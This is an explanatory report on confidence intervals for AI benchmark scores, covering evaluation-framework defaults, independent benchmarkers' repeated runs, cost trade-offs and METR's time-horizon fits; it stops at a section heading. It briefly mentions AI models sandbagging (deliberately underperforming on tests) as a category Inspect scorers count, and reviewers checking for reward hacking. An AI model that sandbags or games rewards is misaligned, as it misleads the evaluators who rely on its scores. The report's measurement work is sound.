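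The number of wrong answers therefore matters as well as the number of questions. A common textbook rule is to use the basic formula only when there are at least ten right and ten wrong answers. A model that scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond gets about seven wrong, and one that scores 99.5% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions gets five wrong. As models approach 100%, the basic formula becomes unreliable on benchmarks that were once large enough for it.

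The basic formula works for partial credit and for scores averaged over several trials, whereas the Wilson formula is only for independent right-or-wrong answers. For small samples of scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a logit-t interval, which is calculated on a transformed scale so that it cannot extend below 0 or above 1.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Even a well-calculated interval can mislead readers who don't know what it is meant to cover. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two measures of performance. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider universe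 of similar questions.

The best estimate of both is usually the same number, the average score. The standard errors differ:

SE_generalized = √( ( Var(x) + E[σ_i²] / K ) / n )

SE_benchmark = √( E[σ_i²] / (K × n) )

Var(x) is the between-question variance, E[σ_i²] is the average within-question variance, and K is the number of trials per question, as in Anthropic's guidance. The interval for generalized accuracy must be wider because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. The interval for benchmark accuracy does not include Var(x) because the questions are fixed.

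Take the earlier example of a model that scores 80% on GPQA Diamond, with a between-question variance of 0.11 and a within-question variance of 0.05. The 95% intervals are:

| Trials per question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 5.6 points | ± 3.1 points |
| 5 | ± 4.8 points | ± 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | ± 4.6 points | ± 0 points |

The choice can affect whether the data show that one model is better than another. Suppose a second model with the same variances scores 77%, both models have five trials per question, and their question scores have a correlation of 0.5. The interval around the 3-point lead is about ±2 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.8 points for generalized accuracy. The first model is clearly better on these 198 questions, but the data don't show that it is better on questions of this kind in general.

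An interval for benchmark accuracy usually requires at least two trials per question, because a single run cannot show how much of the variance is within questions. If p_i is the share of the K trials that the model got right on question i, the standard error is

SE_benchmark = (1/n) × √( Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (K − 1) )

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the sum. If every question is like that, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is the same failure as with a score of 30 out of 30.

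### What the wrong interval costs

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most of the variance was between problems.

Treating the 495 answers as independent typically gave an interval half the correct width for generalized accuracy and twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy. To check coverage, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with variances like those of one of the models, Qwen-Plus. The table shows how often each 95% interval contained the true value.

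| Method | Full width (points) | Contained benchmark accuracy | Contained generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all 495 answers as independent | 8.4 | 100% | 66.6% |
| Resample problems, then runs | 17.3 | 100% | 95.6% |
| Use only within-question variance | 4.1 | 93.6% | 34.7% |

In simulations based on two other models, the interval for benchmark accuracy contained generalized accuracy 48.4% of the time for one model and 11.7% for the other. The lowest figure was for the model whose results varied least between runs. Very consistent answers make benchmark accuracy look precise, but they are not evidence of how the model would do on other problems.

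With intervals suited to generalized accuracy, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

### NIST's test on 22 models

Keller and colleagues compared methods on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the ordinary standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running more trials per question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and a generalized linear mixed model narrowed them further.

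The simplest such model assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and it treats the difficulties as random draws from a single, usually normal, distribution. This structure uses information that a plain average does not use, so it can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely from the same answers. The estimates were similar to the plain averages.

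Testers can also use the mixed model to learn about the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-validity task. On the table-reading task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. This difference doesn't show in the average, but it affects how much repeated trials would help.

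NIST claims this extra precision only for mixed models that are "well specified", meaning that their structure fits the data. If the question difficulties formed two distinct groups, for example, a model that assumes a single normal distribution might describe them badly, and the interval could be wrong. Testers can check some of a model's assumptions against the data, but this is difficult with few questions. Arawjo considers mixed models hard to fit to small evaluations and notes that NIST's analysis covers only right-or-wrong answers.

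### Which accuracy to report

NIST lets testers choose but asks them to state their choice explicitly. Benchmark accuracy makes most sense when the questions themselves are of interest. Someone who reruns GPQA Diamond to check a published score uses the same 198 questions, so only the variation between runs matters. For the model at 80%, two single runs would typically differ by about 2.2 points, and a much larger gap would suggest a difference in the setup.

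*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) adds two cases, comparing two models on the same problems and auditing a fixed bank of test items. Ye's example is a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, so its accuracy on the benchmark has no sampling noise. With 100 problems, the basic formula would still give an interval of 9.8 points either side.

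Benchmark accuracy also requires no assumption about where the questions came from. This is an advantage because few benchmark makers draw their questions at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the most recent LeetCode problems, and they describe a wider population as an idealization in their case.

The argument for generalized accuracy is that people rarely care about the particular questions in a benchmark. The answers to GPQA Diamond are known, so a high score is interesting because it suggests that the model can answer other hard science questions. Miller's formulas are meant for generalized accuracy, and Ye accepts that broad claims about how a training method affects a model's abilities usually concern the wider population of questions too. For such claims, an interval that ignores the choice of questions omits what is often the largest source of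 error.

Testers often don't say what their intervals are meant to cover. A plain-language summary by Bowyer and colleagues explains a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect from running the benchmark many times. That describes variation on a fixed set of questions, but the basic formula also includes variation between questions, so repeated scores would usually fall in a narrower range. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, is clearer. It checks its intervals by keeping the questions fixed and simulating 1,000 new evaluations with four answers per question, so the intervals are for accuracy on those questions. System cards that resample only a model's attempts also give intervals for accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

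A reader who takes an interval for generalized accuracy as one for benchmark accuracy will be too cautious, but with the opposite mistake, a "95%" interval can contain generalized accuracy less than 50% of the time. The wider interval, for generalized accuracy, is therefore safer when a tester doesn't know which accuracy readers will have in mind.

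## What open evaluation frameworks calculate by default

Testers rarely program these formulas themselves. They run an evaluation framework, which is software that asks a model a benchmark's questions, grades the answers and calculates the score. A tester who accepts the framework's default settings gets whichever error bar its developers chose, or none.

Five open frameworks cover much of this work. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, and UK AISI maintains Inspect. Stanford University publishes HELM, OpenAI publishes simple-evals, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publishes lighteval. The table shows what each one calculates by default. The last three rows describe the public code as of 2025.

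| Framework | Default figure | Since | Several trials per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Standard error | 2021 | Keeps only the first, for most metrics |
| Inspect | Standard error | 2024 | Averages them for each question first |
| lighteval | Standard error | 2024 | Combines them into one value per question |
| HELM | Standard deviation between prompt variants | 2022 | Averages each trial over all questions |
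| simple-evals | Standard deviation of single answers | 2024 | Counts each as a separate answer |

### lm-evaluation-harness

In its *Metrics* code, lm-evaluation-harness calculates the standard error of a plain average by dividing the sample standard deviation of the question scores by √n, where n is the number of questions. Miller recommends this formula, which also works for partial credit.

For metrics that are not averages of question scores, the harness estimates the standard error with the bootstrap. BLEU, for example, measures how many word sequences a whole set of translations shares with the reference texts, so there is no score for each question. The harness resamples the texts, recalculates BLEU each time and takes the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. It does the same for medians, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) and F1 scores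 calculated over a whole test. The default is 100,000 resamples, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.scorers*. NVIDIA's evaluation software offers a similar bootstrap, but with 10,000 resamples and a 95% interval as the result.

According to a code comment in the harness, its bootstrap slightly underestimates the standard error, equivalent to dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the variance. With 50 questions, the standard error is only 1% too small. A bigger problem is that setting the number of resamples to zero also turns off the standard error for plain averages, which need no resampling. The results then show "N/A".

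The harness reduces repeated trials to one value per question before it calculates the standard error, so it does not treat the trials as independent. For most metrics, it keeps the first trial and discards the rest. A tester who runs four trials therefore gets the precision of one unless they choose another method. The main exception is exact matching of generated answers, which uses pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k attempts is right. With k = 1, this is the average over all trials. A task may still include a filter that drops every answer but the first before scoring, as the documentation's sample configuration does.

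The harness functions that calculate the standard error take a list of scores without information about groups, so they cannot adjust for clustering. On DROP, they give the unclustered standard error, which Miller found to be a third of the clustered one.

### Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect in April 2024. Its early documentation described built-in scorers that reported accuracy with a bootstrap standard error from 1,000 resamples. According to UK AISI's *Changelog*, on 2 August 2024, three months before Anthropic's guidance, Inspect replaced the bootstrap with the ordinary standard error formula and began averaging each question's trials before calculating anything else. Until then, it had apparently treated every trial as a separate score, which makes the standard error too small. Anthropic later pointed to Inspect's handling of trials, which Inspect calls "epochs", as correct.

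UK AISI added the other options later, and none is on by default. It added clustering on 14 February 2025, three months after Anthropic recommended it, but did not add a function for confidence intervals until 21 August 2026 or one for Wilson intervals until 2 September 2026. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, most built-in scorers report accuracy and the standard error, while the perplexity scorers report no uncertainty.

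The default therefore still gives a standard error of zero for any perfect score. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the general interval function, ci(), multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution, which is larger than 1.96 for small samples (2.01 for 50 questions and 2.26 for 10). A perfect score thus also gets an interval of zero width. UK AISI recommends the Wilson function for right-or-wrong answers.

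UK AISI suggests using ci() to check whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, but Anthropic's guidance shows that this test is unreliable. Inspect's built-in metrics do not include a paired comparison, so a tester has to calculate one from each question's scores in the logs.

To cluster, a user names a field stored with each question, such as a passage number. UK AISI's own example clusters GPQA by "category". If the categories are biology, physics and chemistry, the multiplier in ci() rises to 4.30, because three clusters are too few to estimate the variation between clusters precisely. Category is also a doubtful choice of unit, because the three sciences are not a random sample.

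Two further defaults affect safety evaluations in particular. Some scorers sort a model's behaviour into categories, such as "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). Inspect can report how often each category occurred, but it counts every trial as a separate observation and gives no standard error. A user who puts those counts into the Wilson formula therefore treats repeated trials as independent.

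Since September 2026, Inspect has required more than half of the AI models on a grading panel to agree on a grade. If they don't, Inspect leaves the question unscored and excludes it from the average, so the n in the standard error can be smaller than the number of questions in the benchmark.

### lighteval, HELM and simple-evals

Lighteval closely follows lm-evaluation-harness. It calculates standard errors with the usual formula for averages and the bootstrap for other metrics, and prints them in their own column.

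HELM calculates its standard deviation across trials, which differ in the worked examples that the prompt shows the model before the test question. It averages each trial over all the questions, then calculates how much those averages vary. This helps show how sensitive a score is to the prompt, but it leaves out the uncertainty due to the choice of test questions, which are the same in every trial. With a single trial, the standard deviation is zero.

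By default, simple-evals reports a standard deviation, which users can easily mistake for a standard error. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 49 points for a score of 60%, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or 5,000. Users have to divide it by √n to get the standard error. When simple-evals runs GPQA several times, it copies the whole question list for each trial, so dividing by the square root of the number of entries treats the copies as new questions. The code does calculate a bootstrap standard error for HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI added in 2025.

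### One set of answers, four standard errors

Suppose a model attempts 50 unrelated questions four times each. It answers 20 of them correctly every time, 20 correctly twice and 10 incorrectly every time. That makes 120 correct answers out of 200, or 60%.

Inspect's default is to average the trials first, which gives 20 scores of 1, 20 of 0.5 and 10 of 0. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 20 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.6² = 7.0, so

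SE_averaged = √( 7.0 / 49 / 50 ) ≈ 5.35 points

Another way is to keep all 200 trials and cluster them by question. A question that the model always gets right contributes four trials, each 0.4 above the mean, for a total of 1.6. The totals for the other two kinds of question are −0.4 and −2.4. Anthropic's clustered formula gives

SE_clustered = √( 20 × 1.6² + 20 × 0.4² + 10 × 2.4² ) / 200 ≈ 5.29 points

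The small gap between these results exists only because the clustered formula lacks the n − 1 correction. Multiplying by √(50/49) removes it.

Pooling treats the 200 trials as answers to 200 different questions:

SE_pooled = √( 0.6 × 0.4 / 199 ) ≈ 3.47 points

By default, lm-evaluation-harness usually uses only the first trial. If the model gets ten of the 20 uncertain questions right on that trial, its score is again 60%, with a standard error of 7.00 points.

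| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval, estimate ± 1.96 SE |
|---|---|---|
| First trial only | 7.00 | 46.3% to 73.7% |
| Average trials, then calculate | 5.35 | 49.5% to 70.5% |
| Cluster trials by question | 5.29 | 49.6% to 70.4% |
| Pool all trials | 3.47 | 53.2% to 66.8% |

The first three methods are all valid for generalized accuracy, although the first uses only a quarter of the data. Pooling is invalid because it understates the standard error, and the problem gets worse as the number of trials grows. With 100 trials per question and the same success rates, the pooled standard error would fall to 0.7 points, while averaging each question's trials first would still give 5.35. The pooled figure is also wrong for benchmark accuracy, which covers only these 50 questions and has a correct standard error of 2.6 points with four trials.

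Inspect pools the trials if a user switches off the averaging step and doesn't cluster. The bootstrap gives the same wrong answer if it resamples single trials. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a guide from the job site's engineers, compares five ways of resampling on simulated data. It recommends resampling questions, each with all its trials, and running three or five trials per question if the budget allows. Resampling by question would give a standard error of about 5.29 points on the data above.

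Wilson intervals can be too wide when each question is run several times. If Inspect averages the trials first, its Wilson function uses only the average score and the number of questions, so the interval is 46.2% to 72.4% however many trials the tester ran. UK AISI describes such an interval as a little wider than necessary, but this one is over a fifth wider than the t interval of 49.3% to 70.7%. To use the extra trials, a tester can switch off averaging and cluster the results by question. Inspect's formula then counts the 200 trials as about 84 independent answers, and the interval narrows to 49.0% to 70.0%.

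Users can also combine trials in ways that change the score. In the example, the model got 40 of the 50 questions right at least once in four attempts, so its pass@4 is 80%, with a standard error of 5.7 points. It got 20 right all four times, which gives a score of 40% with a standard error of 7.0 points. The 5.35-point error bar applies only to the 60% average.

### Where the standard error gets lost

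Most users of lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect get a standard error by default, so when a published result lacks one, it is often because someone left it out. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, used lm-evaluation-harness to rank thousands of open models between 2023 and 2025. Its downloadable result files included a standard error for each score, but its public table omitted them and showed the scores and their average to two decimal places.

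OpenAI's results table for simple-evals has a column for each benchmark but, again, none for uncertainty. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI released the library to be transparent about the accuracy figures it publishes with new models. Readers can estimate the standard error for benchmarks scored right or wrong, but not for DROP, where the table gives an F1 score.

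Inspect can drop the standard error earlier, while the tester is setting up the evaluation. Since September 2024, metrics that a user specifies for a task have replaced the built-in ones instead of adding to them, so a tester who adds a custom metric loses the standard error unless they list it again. UK AISI's example of a breakdown by subject gives a standard error only for the whole benchmark. Each subject gets an accuracy score with no error bar, although these scores rest on fewer questions and are less certain than the overall one.

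Inspect's log viewer also shows only one headline number for each evaluation in its list of results, normally the accuracy. The table that Inspect exports for analysis has a separate column for that number's standard error, which testers lose if they copy results from the list instead.

Lm-evaluation-harness prints the standard error after a ± sign, under the heading "Stderr". If a tester copies "60.0 ± 5.3" into a paper without that heading, readers can't tell that 5.3 is one standard error.

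## How independent benchmarkers repeat runs and report the spread

Independent benchmarkers test many developers' models under the same conditions and publish the results as rankings. Many now run each question several times, especially on small benchmarks, but they differ in how they report the remaining uncertainty.

### What each organisation runs and reports

Epoch AI runs its evaluations in Inspect. It tests most models 16 times each on GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME exam, and 8 times on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI calls the one-standard-error range on its main chart a confidence interval, but such a range contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 13 evaluations that the group runs itself, and these run counts cover only three of them.

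Epoch AI's public logs for GPQA Diamond include the grade for every answer, so readers can calculate a paired comparison of two models. They can't do this for MATH Level 5 because of an unresolved copyright question. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the logs cover only ten public questions.

The company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into a single score, the Intelligence Index. It runs each task one, three or five times, depending on the evaluation, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It also publishes separate ratings, with 95% intervals, for office work (GDPval-AA) and for short videos made with code (Code2Video-AA). Both ratings are based on language models' judgments of pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis warns that the Code2Video-AA interval reflects only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between design briefs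 or between repeated runs.

*MathArena* (2025) gives each model four attempts at every problem in a recent mathematics competition. The colour of each cell in its leaderboard shows how many of the four attempts succeeded.

| Benchmarker | Trials per question | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 16 or 8 on three benchmarks, for most models | One standard error either side, on the main chart |
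| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 1, 3 or 5 | A 95% interval of less than ±1%, stated for version 4.0 in the methodology |
| Artificial Analysis, GDPval-AA and Code2Video-AA | 1 | A 95% interval for each rating |
| MathArena | 4 | An interval for accuracy on the fixed questions, plus each problem's pass rate |

### What the extra runs buy

Sixteen trials make a GPQA Diamond score very repeatable. In the earlier example of a model at 80%, they narrow the 95% interval for benchmark accuracy from ±3.1 points to ±0.8. The interval for generalized accuracy narrows only from ±5.6 points to ±4.7, and five trials would be enough to narrow it to ±4.8.

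A tester with a fixed budget of N attempts has to divide them between questions and trials. With K trials per question, the budget covers N/K questions, and the variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

Var(s̄) = ( K × Var(x) + E[σ_i²] ) / N

Adding a new question always reduces the variance more than running an old one a second time, provided that the new question costs the same and comes from the same population. Repeated trials make sense when no new questions are available. Artificial Analysis mostly follows this logic. It asks 3,000 factual questions and 1,000 expert exam questions once each, but runs a set of 40 physics problems five times.

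Some benchmarkers reduce the number of questions instead. Vals AI ran its version of the MATH benchmark, since archived, on a sample of 500 of the 5,000 test problems. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 500 problems and 0.4 with all 5,000. If a third of the variance came from the model's results varying between trials of the same question, even unlimited trials of the 500 problems would only reduce the standard error from 1.3 points to 1.1.

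*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' reasoning with people's, separates the error due to variation between runs from the error due to the choice of questions. It has 37 questions, and its makers ran each of the main models five times. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, while the total uncertainty of a single run was 0.17. The choice of questions must therefore account for about 0.15, since the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. Averaging five runs would reduce the total uncertainty only from 0.17 to about 0.15.

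The benchmark's makers convert each model's score into a percentile of human performance, so the sampling of human participants adds error, about as much as the sampling of questions. GPT-5 reached the 98th percentile, with a 95% interval of 96 to 98 when they counted only the variation between runs and 86 to 100 when they counted all sources of error. For GPT-4.1, at the 53rd percentile, the interval grew from 45–61 to 0–91. Counting only the variation between runs therefore makes GPT-4.1 look like an average human, even though its percentile is almost entirely uncertain.

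Readers can make a similar comparison from a grid like MathArena's, but not from a ranking that gives only the average. Suppose a competition has 30 problems, and a model solves 18 of them in all four attempts, four in three attempts, four in two and four in none. Its score is 76.7%. For benchmark accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval of 5.0 points either side. For generalized accuracy, treating the 30 pass rates as question scores gives a standard error of 6.4 points and an interval of 12.6 points either side.

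High scores on a short test are also hard to compare, because very few answers separate the models. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* ranks GPT-5.2 first at 99.0%, GPT-5 Codex second at 98.7% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview third at 97.0%. With 30 problems and ten trials of each, these scores correspond to 297, 296 and 291 correct answers out of 300, so GPT-5.2 leads by one answer. If its three failures were on three different problems, its standard error would be about 0.6 points even with the same 30 problems, so a repeat could easily reverse the top two. Artificial Analysis has since retired the benchmark.

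Some benchmarkers repeat runs for a different purpose, to measure reliability. On AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test with 80 questions, Artificial Analysis counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all five trials. The five trials don't make this score more precise, because each question still contributes a single one or zero. At a score of 60%, the interval is 10.7 points either side, the same as for a single run of an ordinary 80-question test.

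### Intervals calculated from the spread between runs

A tester who has only the total score of each run can calculate an interval from those totals. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) does this with eight runs as standard. It divides the standard deviation of the run scores, s, by the square root of the number of runs, R, and multiplies by a value from the t distribution:

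ā ± t × s / √R

Here ā is the average score, and t is 2.36 for eight runs. If the eight scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval extends 1.7 points either side of the average. Every run uses the same tasks, so the interval is for accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks.

The standard deviation is an estimate, with a relative error of about 1/√(2(R − 1)) for R runs. For eight runs this is 27%, and *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* warns that an apparent difference in stability between two models may not mean anything. For three runs, which Artificial Analysis uses for several agent tests, it is 50%. Testers with so few runs can estimate the within-question variance better from the individual tasks, because dozens of tasks contain far more information about it than three totals.

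### The interval for the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1% for version 4.0 of its index, published in January 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, the estimate came from experiments with more than ten repeats on certain models. The current methodology, for version 5.0.1, does not appear to give an interval for the index, though it describes intervals for the two ratings above.

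The Decoder reported the first results for version 4.0 as 50 points for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If "1%" means one index point and the true interval is close to that limit, the interval for the difference between two models is about ±1.4 points. GPT-5.2's one-point lead is smaller than that, so a reader could not be sure it was ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, even before accounting for the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

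Repeating the index measures only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis publishes enough about version 5.0.1 for a rough estimate of both. The index is a weighted average, so if the evaluations are independent, its standard error is

SE_index = √( Σ w_j² × SE_j² )

where w_j is the weight of evaluation j and SE_j is its standard error. Take a model that scores 50% on every evaluation, with two thirds of the variance between questions and one third within them. For simplicity, treat every result as right or wrong and leave out AA-Briefcase, whose score is a rating. The last column shows how much each of the others contributes to the variance of the index when the choice of questions counts.

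| Evaluation | Subject | Weight | Tasks | Trials | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work in a terminal | 15% | 70 | 3 | 35% |
| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | Research physics | 10% | 40 | 5 | 25% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 3 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software tasks in a terminal | 10% | 66 | 3 | 16% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 100 | 5 | 3% |
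| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | 1% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | 5% | 657 | 1 | 1% |
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% | 91 | 1 | Left out |

The 95% interval is about ±1.0 points for these exact questions and ±2.6 points for questions of these kinds in general. The first figure is close to what Artificial Analysis stated for version 4.0, which suggests that its estimate was reasonable for the variation it covered. If two such models' expected scores on the questions have a correlation of 0.5, one must lead by about 2.8 points to be significantly better on questions of these kinds in general.

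Almost all of the uncertainty comes from four evaluations that make up half of the index and have only 308 tasks between them. The 4,000 questions in HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience make up a quarter of the index but add hardly any uncertainty. These figures are approximate because real models score differently on each evaluation, and two of the tests give partial credit, which usually reduces the variance.

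AA-Briefcase would add some uncertainty to the index. Artificial Analysis converts the AA-Briefcase rating so that an error of 40 rating points changes the index by 0.3 points. The 91 AA-Briefcase tasks belong to four scenarios, and tasks in the same scenario share files and context. Treating each scenario as a cluster gives only four clusters, which is too few for a reliable clustered standard error.

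The physics set contains 40 of an original 70 problems, leaving out those that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The smaller set makes the gaps between strong models look larger without adding any evidence. A lead of two problems is 2.9 percentage points on the full set and 5 percentage points on the subset.

Repeated runs also don't reveal the effect of anything that stays the same in every run. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August 2026, scores rose slightly although the tested models had not changed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes many other choices, starting with the prompt, that make evaluation scores hard to compare. The Decoder reports from Epoch AI's tests that the company hosting an open model can also affect its score.

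In Epoch AI's results, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The standard error is at most 2.5 points, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and Epoch AI gives no credit for such answers. More runs would have made the average more precise but would not have corrected for these formatting failures.

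### Epoch AI's check of developers' own scores

Repeated runs by an outside tester can show whether developers exaggerate their results. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It chose the best-performing model it had tested from each developer. Seven of the published scores came from the developers' papers, blog posts or model documentation. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

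For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been significant at the 5% level. The last column below shows how large each model's gap would have had to be to reach that threshold.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's SE (points) | Gap (points) | Gap needed (points) |
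|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

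None of the gaps is significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.32. Epoch AI concludes that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overestimation seems rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting over several answers.

The result is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test could not have detected small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points are about the size expected for generalized accuracy, but the smaller standard error for benchmark accuracy is the right one for a rerun of the same 198 questions. The gaps also suggest that Epoch AI's standard errors are too large for this purpose. If they were the right size, about one gap in three should exceed one standard error, but none of the eight does.

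A test that accounts for both scores coming from the same questions would be much more sensitive. A gap of 3.2 points would be significant with the within-question variance of 0.05 from the earlier example, 16 runs by Epoch AI and one by the developer. If the developer had averaged ten runs, 1.3 points would be enough. Several gaps in the table are about that size or larger. The test would still not show what caused a gap, because a developer's prompt might suit its own model better.

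The results suggest a small difference, but seven or eight models are too few to confirm it. The seven scores from developers themselves average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points if each model counts as one observation. Including Mistral Large lowers the average difference to 0.7 points and widens the interval to −0.7 to 2.0, which includes zero.

The choice of models also matters. The 10-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than three times Epoch AI's standard error, so that model would have failed the test. It was not included because the study covers only one model per developer, and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit and notes that its test cannot detect systematic errors in its own method.

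### What another run costs

Cost is probably the main reason benchmarkers run so few trials of agent tasks. AA-Briefcase allows a model up to 500 steps on each task, and Artificial Analysis runs each task only once. Epoch AI relies on outside leaderboards for some benchmarks because running them itself would be "prohibitively expensive", which leaves it with less insight into how those scores came about.

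The Decoder published Artificial Analysis' costs for running version 4.0 of the whole index on four leading models:

| Model | Cost of the index | Cost of ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $2,322 | $23,220 |
| Grok 4 | $1,574 | $15,740 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,510 | $15,100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $988 | $9,880 |

Artificial Analysis repeated the index more than ten times only for certain models and applied the resulting interval to the rest, which is understandable at these prices. But the noise varies by model, so a single interval is too narrow for some models and too wide for others.

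Costs also vary greatly between systems on the same test. IntuitionLabs' *Reading AI Benchmark Results* cites figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. One commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while a system that repeatedly refines its answers scored 54% at $30 per task. One trial of 100 tasks would cost $220 with the first and $3,000 with the second. Sixteen trials, Epoch AI's usual number on GPQA Diamond, would cost $48,000 with the second.

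Extra trials often narrow the interval little for their cost. In the example for version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, tripling the number of trials on every evaluation would roughly triple the cost and narrow the interval for generalized accuracy from ±2.6 points to ±2.5. Doubling the number of tasks, with the same number of trials for each, would narrow it to ±1.9 points and double the running costs, but someone would first have to write the new tasks.

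## Confidence intervals on time horizons and capability indices

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average, so its standard error can be calculated from the standard errors of its parts. Other headline numbers come from fitting a curve to hundreds of results, so the formulas for averages don't apply directly. The best known of these is the time horizon, which METR calculates from a model's success at tasks of different lengths.

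### From human task times to the 50% point

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to compare models as far apart in capability as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. A single benchmark can't compare such models well, because models soon reach its maximum score.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 hours, for example, is 4 hours (√(2 × 8)), not 5. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality testing.

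The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the attempts for reward hacking, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + e^( −β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) ) )

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task. The fit estimates the horizon h and the slope β, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

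If h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed at 65% of 5-hour tasks and 35% of 20-hour tasks. The curve reaches 80% at about 2 hours, the model's 80% time horizon.

### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

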